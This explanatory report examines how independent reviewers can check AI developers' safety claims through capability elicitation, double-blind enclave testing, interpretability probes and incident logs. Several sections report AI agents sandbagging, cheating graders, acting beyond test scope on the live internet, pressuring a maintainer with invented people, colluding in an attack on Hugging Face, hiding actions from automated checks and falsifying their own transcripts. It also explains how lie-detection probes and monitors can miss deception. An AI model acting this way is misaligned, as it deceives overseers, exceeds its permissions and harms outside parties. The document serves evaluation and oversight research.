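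The case for fine-tuning comes partly from an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests while others were harmless decoys. According to UK AISI, a second team then tried ten ways of telling them apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but that training on a single correct demonstration consistently did.

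The same training sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so a jump after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This matters less when the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous skill, because the developer can hardly say that if one worked example is enough to produce the skill. However, the researchers had trained the underperforming models to behave that way, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might be harder to restore.

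Some tests are too expensive for an outsider to repeat. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the major developers could run such an experiment, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its rollouts and methods and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the advice. This was a useful check on the method, but the assessors still had to rely on OpenAI to run the experiment properly.

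Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer can run a ready-made test in that time, but would struggle to build, debug and rerun a new one.

### The procedure

1. Rerun the developer's test unchanged, with the same checkpoint, prompts, tools, limits and grader. A very different score suggests a changed model, a missing setting or a reporting error.
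2. Rerun it with stronger elicitation, making one change at a time.
3. Add a private test of the same skill, which the developer cannot have trained the model on.
4. Read the failures and sort them into refusals, broken tasks, deliberate underperformance and real limits. Read the successes too, because some may be cheating.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 40 network intrusion tasks. The developer's threshold for adding stronger safeguards is 20. After several changes to the test, the reviewer finds that the model solves 22.

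With only 40 tasks, both scores are uncertain. If the tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval for the model's success rate of 18% to 45% using the developer's score and 40% to 69% using the reviewer's. The intervals overlap slightly, which might suggest that the two results are compatible.

But both parties used the same tasks, so the reviewer should compare the results task by task. Suppose the reviewer's run solved 11 tasks that the developer's run had failed, and failed one that the developer's run had solved. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of these 12 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would be:

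2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.6%

Luck is therefore a poor explanation. To find a better one, the reviewer looks at how the score rose as each change was added to the earlier ones.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | What the transcripts show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's test, unchanged | 13 | Two tasks gained and one lost, for no visible reason |
| Helpful-only version | 16 | Three tasks that the model had refused |
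| Two tasks repaired | 18 | A missing file had made both impossible |
| Better tools and twice the time | 22 | Four runs that had previously hit the time limit |

The first row makes it unlikely that the model changed or the score was misreported. The later gains are too small to interpret from the totals alone. If three results change at random, there is a one in four chance that they all change in the same direction. The transcripts are better evidence because they show the refusals, the missing file and the time limit.

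The order of the changes can also make the table misleading. If the model needed both the helpful-only version to avoid refusing a task and the longer limit to finish it, the table shows the success only under the longer limit, which was added later. The reviewer can check for this by starting from the final set-up and removing one change at a time.

Next, the reviewer gives the model 20 private tasks of similar difficulty, and it solves 10. That is consistent with a success rate of 55%. If it had solved only 3, luck would be very unlikely to explain the drop. Instead, the model might have seen the original tasks in training, or the new tasks might be harder than the reviewer thought.

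The 22 successes could still overstate what the model can do. If it solved four of them by reading the answer from the grader's files, only 18 count, which is below the threshold again. The reviewer should also check the original 18 failures. If the chain of thought in several of them shows the model working out the right answer and then submitting a wrong one, the reviewer should fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions and repeat the test.

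Reviewers can also overestimate a model's capability by trying many set-ups and reporting only the best score. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of passing each one under any of ten set-ups. The average score would be 12, but the best of the ten would typically be 16 or 17 by chance. The reviewer should rerun the best-scoring set-up and report the new score.

If the count of 22 holds up under these checks, the developer can no longer use its test to claim that the model is below the threshold. The interval extends down to 40%, so the reviewer can't be sure that the model would solve more than half of all such tasks. But the developer's claim needs evidence that the model's success rate is low, and neither party has that evidence.

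### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had much of the access listed in the first table for its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex scaffolding, and updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire. METR still could not robustly measure the model's capabilities.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

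| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The range is so wide partly because few tasks are long enough to measure such a capable model. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

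All three rules are flawed. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be better. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR thinks their exact wording affects how often models cheat. In a test of hacking ability, breaking into the grader would itself be evidence of some hacking skill.

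METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the independent test relied on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach even the lower "High" threshold, which METR's conclusion does not confirm.

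METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and reported the problem. METR would worry more about a later model that showed few such faults, since it might have learned to hide them. METR thinks that traditional pre-release tests can't settle whether a model is hiding its faults, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Tests that models outgrow

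In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, which was precise enough to be useful. By June 2026, METR could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so through testing alone.

Later assessments have relied more on the developer. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning, but METR drew mainly on material Anthropic supplied (scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview), along with background on earlier models. METR also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and published the summary in November. METR calls this snapshot "Model 3 Early"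 in its later report on Anthropic's research. In all three cases, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. If the hardest available tasks are too easy, the reviewer has to build harder ones, because more access to the model won't fix the test. Long tasks are slow to write and expensive to check with human experts.

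Government institutes repeat tests partly to check whether the tests are sound. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models, to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Its *Incident Report* says that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. An evaluator reading only the scores could have mistaken the effect of this error for a limit on the model's ability.

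Another team can repeat a dangerous capability test only if the first team publishes its settings. A network of government institutes has started to issue shared advice on this. One example, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

### Hiding the questions and the weights

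When a reviewer sends a private test to the developer's servers, it exposes the questions to the developer. The developer can promise not to log them, but the reviewer has to trust that promise. The reviewer could instead run the test on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's weights.

In August 2026, Google tried a way around this with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which AVERI could not see the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Google could not see AVERI's questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

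Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud computer. The chip creates a new encryption key for its memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
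2. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key based on secrets built in at the factory. Each party compares the measurement with the software it expects. This check is called attestation.
3. If the measurements match, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
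5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should receive them.

AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, took no payment, and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

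The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to earlier measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did. The pilot still went well beyond a 2024 trial in which, according to OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tested the idea with GPT-2, an old public model, and public test data.

Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. Gemini needed some proprietary code that Google could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what was in it, and Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

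This last gap seems the most serious. An enclave is meant to protect users from the cloud provider, assuming the provider and the chipmaker don't collude. Here Google was the cloud provider, the developer under test and part of the checking process. The test would be more convincing if it ran on another company's cloud and an independent party verified the attestation.

The pilot also tested whether the model would produce harmful content, not how capable it is with its safeguards removed. A reviewer trying to improve elicitation would need to change the scaffolding many times, but this procedure requires both sides to approve the code before it runs. The pilot's model fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many. For now, the method is best suited to a fixed private test near the end of a review.

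### When testing causes harm

Strong elicitation can mean removing a model's safeguards and giving it powerful tools. In July 2026, that combination caused real incidents at two of OpenAI's outside testers.

Irregular, a security company, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The exercise also had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain. According to OpenAI, the model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation, and used credentials it found to operate the site.

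The UK institute had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

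The activity began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring didn't catch it until 28 July. Staff then contained it within about an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "You just don't test without monitoring" and called a lack of monitoring the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies.

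Poor containment can also make test results unreliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. When one agent's work helps another, their runs are not independent, so the usual uncertainty calculations no longer apply.

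The UK institute is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards, and what it expects of testers on handling credentials, stopping tests and reporting incidents. Tighter controls may lower scores, because an agent without a tool it needs can look weaker than it is. Giving agents a local copy of approved tools would partly prevent this.

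Developers can reasonably insist on isolation and live monitoring before giving outsiders helpful-only models. If they instead cited these incidents as a reason to stop giving access, they would not remove the risk, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own internal testing. They would also leave nobody outside the company able to check the scores.

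## Checking claims about what happens inside the model

A model may score well on a test only because it recognised the test, so developers have begun to support safety claims with interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. A developer might report that it found no internal sign of deception during testing, or that the model behaved the same when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Few people outside the company can examine the tools used to support either claim.

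### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers might build a probe, or activation classifier, to detect lies by running the model on 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 lies and recording the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is higher for the lies than for the honest answers. The sum for a new answer is the probe's score, and a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

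A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features. It learns to rebuild each set of activations from a handful of its many thousands of features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If one feature responds to "this scenario seems contrived" and "that company name looks made up", they might label it "suspects a test".

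Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers can average the activations for test prompts and subtract the average for ordinary prompts, which leaves a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". If they remove that direction during a sabotage trial, the model should be less aware of the test, and they can see whether it misbehaves more.

### What developers have claimed

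Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with that model in September 2025, had a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Anthropic did the same experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to an online summary of the results, suppressing these representations made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

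Anthropic used interpretability to support the unflattering claim that Claude Mythos 5 is aware its occasional reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated behaviour tests, and a judge model scored them. The judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

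Outsiders could verify very little of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether test awareness made the model look safer than it is. This matters because Anthropic's August safety case bases its claim about hidden misalignment partly on an alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

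Outsiders can test one of Anthropic's methods, but only on models other than Anthropic's own. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, checked the findings with other methods, and released code and trained tools for open models. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, warns that this kind of tool may confabulate.

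### Whose tools, whose labels

A reviewer who accepts a developer's lie-detection probe also accepts its training examples, its definition of a lie and its alarm threshold. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight published probes and found that they differed mainly in their training data. A developer who shares a probe without its training data therefore leaves out much of what a reviewer needs.

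Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reran a well-known 2025 probe whose creators had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. They found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. They could find the error because the code was public. A similar error in a developer's private probe might never be found.

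### Five checks

Suppose a developer reports that its lie probe raised no alarms on 20,000 test transcripts, and that suppressing test awareness did not increase sabotage.

The reviewer can start by rerunning the probe on fresh inputs. Stored activations are enough if the developer records them for transcripts the reviewer chose. The inputs should test whether the probe can distinguish lying from things that resemble it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes failed to distinguish lying from negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produced similar activations. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, probes correctly flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms because of decoy habits such as double negatives.

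Fresh inputs should also include lies that the model was not instructed to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detectors with overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98. These detectors were almost perfect on instructed lies but could barely distinguish spontaneous lies from the truth.

To check the steering claim, the reviewer should compare the developer's direction with random ones, which requires running experiments remotely. Suppose that removing another developer's "test" direction raises sabotage from 4% to 9% of trials. Any large disturbance might do that by making the model erratic, so the reviewer repeats the experiment with 99 random directions of the same size. If the labelled direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1% chance of producing the largest effect of all 100. If 20 random directions have at least as large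 an effect, the result is poor evidence for the label. Most random directions don't correspond to any concept in the model, so the reviewer should also test some that represent unrelated concepts, such as formal language. A similar check on a probe needs only stored activations. The reviewer shuffles the labels, retrains the probe, and sees whether it still appears to work.

The reviewer then tests whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, again through remote experiments, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Changing features in this way, known as steering, can also reveal that a label is incomplete. In Mythos Preview, strengthening directions associated with positive emotions increased destructive actions, which few people would have predicted from the label.

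If the model's behaviour does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because recognising a test may not affect its behaviour or the suppression may have failed. The reviewer can ask the steered model whether it is being tested, read its activations with a separately trained probe, and repeat the trial at several steering strengths. If the model still recognises the test, the developer's result does not show how it would behave when it doesn't.

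A planted fault shows whether the tool can find a problem that is known to exist. Someone fine-tunes a copy of the model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the reviewer runs the developer's tool on the copy. This requires the weights or a remote service that allows fine-tuning. It is hard to be sure that the copy is lying. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it or just learned the phrase. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

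A probe that detects a planted fault in one setting can miss it in another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With business customers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false alarm rate. With free users, for whom the model behaved normally, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, possibly because the model did not "believe" it had the goal in that setting. A reviewer who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of the goal.

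The most demanding check is to build an independent tool. To build a probe, the reviewer needs the model's stored activations on a large training set. Hollinsworth and colleagues have published a suitable set of 163,016 transcripts. Its labels depend on facts that are either stated in the transcript or widely known, so reviewers can reuse it with any competent model. Building an independent sparse autoencoder requires far more activations and, in practice, either access to the model's weights or a long period of remote training.

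### Running experiments without handing over the weights

In remote execution, the reviewer writes a short program that specifies the prompts, the layers to record and any direction to add to or remove from the model's activations. The developer checks the program and runs it on its own servers, which return only agreed results, such as probe scores and the steered model's answers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already runs such experiments on open-weight models.

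Returning scores is also more practical than sending activations. A model might produce 10,000 numbers per layer for every token (a word or part of a word), stored at two bytes each. Recording six layers would then take 120 kilobytes per token, or 24 terabytes for 20,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. The developer also has a security reason to prefer scores, since a large store of activations might help a competitor copy the model.

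The reviewer still has to trust that the server used the right checkpoint and made the requested change. The reviewer can partly test this by requesting a change with an obvious effect, such as setting a whole layer to zero, which should ruin the output. Attestation of the kind Google and AVERI used in their enclave pilot could provide stronger evidence of which software ran.

### How well white-box detectors work

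The table compares white-box tools with simpler methods on the same tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.5. The first row comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which gave an AI investigator different tools and asked it to identify behaviours planted in 56 models.

| Task | White-box result | Simpler method |
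|---|---|---|
| Identify a planted behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 22.3% success with honesty steering; little benefit from sparse autoencoders | 35.5% with ordinary chat; 58.0% with the best prompting tool |
| Detect lies by 13 models trained to lie (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.65 balanced accuracy for the best probe | 0.82 from reading the chain of thought |
| Detect sabotage in simulated agent tasks (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.987 | 0.977 from reading the agent's actions |
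| Detect false denials of a hidden goal in eight models (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Median AUROC of 0.908 | 0.913 from the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" |

The chain-of-thought result in the second row is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose hidden beliefs were readable in the chain of thought. They concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of planted model, using more training data and larger probes. Their results weaken the case against probes in general, but the gap between the two papers shows how much results depend on the particular probe.

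A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of harmless turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. Even the stricter threshold would produce about 1,000 false alarms over 100,000 harmless turns. A developer that reports "no alarms" should therefore state its threshold and the catch rate at that threshold.

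The same problem can make probes look less useful than they are. On the largest Qwen model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a strong text monitor at a 1% false alarm rate. But the text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that probes outperform monitors that do.

### How much access is enough

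Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that safety training can stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal. Apollo also cites an Anthropic analysis in which natural language autoencoders revealed signs of the model's test awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to get activations, fine-tuning access and an endpoint on which they can turn test awareness down. It also asks that outsiders get an equivalent to any kind of access the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

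The results in the table are the main evidence against a general need for activations. The finding by Goyal and colleagues that one hidden layer is nearly enough to detect familiar kinds of lie also weakens the case for full access. Some simple experiments need no internal access. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This quick study covered only one environment, but it measured an effect of test awareness on behaviour using only a prompt.

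These methods may become less useful as models change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observed that models of the time struggled to carry out complex deception without writing out their plans. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite newer evidence that models can do more without written reasoning. Adding a line about testing also can't show what a model would do if it stopped suspecting a test.

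Reviewers could reasonably start with raw chains of thought, output probabilities and control over how a response begins, which are all easier to provide than activations. Apollo's parity rule is most convincing when the developer's own claim is about internals. For example, a company that cites a steering experiment in its safety case has no good reason to refuse to let a reviewer run a version of it remotely.

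### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse OpenAI's models, and Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses. This partly solves the problem of relying on the developer's tools. But Goodfire has close ties to the companies it might be asked to judge. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Goodfire is backed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that, during talks about a possible deal, Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

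The work is meant to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and that purpose may weaken it as evidence more than these ties do. Once engineers have changed a training run in response to Goodfire's tools, a clean reading from those tools is weaker evidence. To find out whether the model had improved or had only stopped triggering the tools, Apollo or METR would need a separate probe that OpenAI's engineers had never used to guide training.

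## Reconstructing incidents from internal logs

A company's incident history shows reviewers what its models have already done, which complements the predictions they can make from probes and capability tests. It includes failures that the safety case treated as unlikely, and how long staff took to notice them. The history should also include near misses, because each one gave the company a chance to find a weakness before it caused harm.

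The technical report that OpenAI published on the Hugging Face break-in describes several such chances:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, approximately | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to agents using a message board, but let the test continue |
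| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its models to the break-in on 20 July |

Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to make the connection. The agents had gone from one server to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in less than 13 hours. A safety case that relies on staff to stop an attack has to explain how they would respond within hours instead of days.

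OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded those monitors after learning what the agents did.

Reviewers can use an incident history only if the company keeps one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A company may have a longer list of incidents only because it looks harder for them.

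### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

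On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the logs.

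The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to request each dataset because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had made the model unavailable to its own researchers as well.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

| Question | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
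| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve a hacking task using one specified flaw; other agents later sent them requests |
| What was the sequence of events? | The main message board started on 8 July, and the attack peaked on 11 July |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks and rarely from people |
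| Did they collaborate? | Yes, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The answer is useful, but it draws attention to the test rather than to how the behaviour arose in training, which the agreement excluded. The investigators also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Redwood Research lists further exclusions: the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

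The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until at least 19 July.

The investigators' private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, which could redact any non-public information, allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

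### How access grew

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take substantial time. The investigators agreed, provided they could describe what was missing.

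To measure the gap, they then took a random sample of 100 messages on the board, identified 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 45%, but even at 45%, most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

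OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the combined total was about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and linked six more to an agent.

OpenAI seems to have found this measurement more persuasive than the earlier request. The fuller data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which the public report would have omitted if the work had ended after the planned two days. Access agreements should therefore let reviewers check the first batch of data for gaps and return to collect more.

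### Transcripts that the agents altered

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that did not match what had happened. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

The agents had found a way to work out the correct answers without solving the tasks. They mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for this, so they experimented with changing the record. Every falsified entry that the investigators found was a small and fairly obvious test.

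The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed falsification by the agent that had started the message board, and more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case up to 13 July but could not rule one out. Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had already gained administrator access to the systems that held it.

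Ordinary technical faults also left gaps. Most transcripts lacked some activity, often because an agent's working environment had reset and wiped the recent record.

The agents openly discussed falsifying their transcripts in their chains of thought, but showed no interest in altering the chains of thought themselves. The investigators weren't sure why, but suggested that training might have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning. This helped the investigation because a reviewer could find an agent's stated plan and then check the actions that followed, but a later model might hide both. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

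### AI tools as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the 1,300 transcripts averaged only one million tokens each (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, ran twelve automated searches across the full set for behaviour such as deceiving humans, and read selected passages themselves.

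The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

The definitions given to the readers also affected the results. One search, which seems to have used a narrow interpretation of the question, found that at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, and found around 50%. A reviewer who reports such a percentage should publish the instructions used to produce it.

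GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved the behaviour.

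The model that read the transcripts for the investigators had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that their AI readers had lied to them, but were not confident they would have caught a lie. With more time, a reviewer could have a different company's model reread a sample. To avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, the reviewer could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines. The reviewer could also test the AI readers by planting examples of deception in the transcripts.

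The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to verify in the time they had. The investigators say they were less sure of their conclusions than they would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand, though they could not have done the work in six days without AI.

### Checking one log against another

Tracing messages to transcripts worked because two systems had recorded the same events. An agent that altered its own transcript did not automatically change the message board. However, OpenAI supplied both records, so comparing them was better for finding accidental gaps than for exposing any dishonesty by OpenAI.

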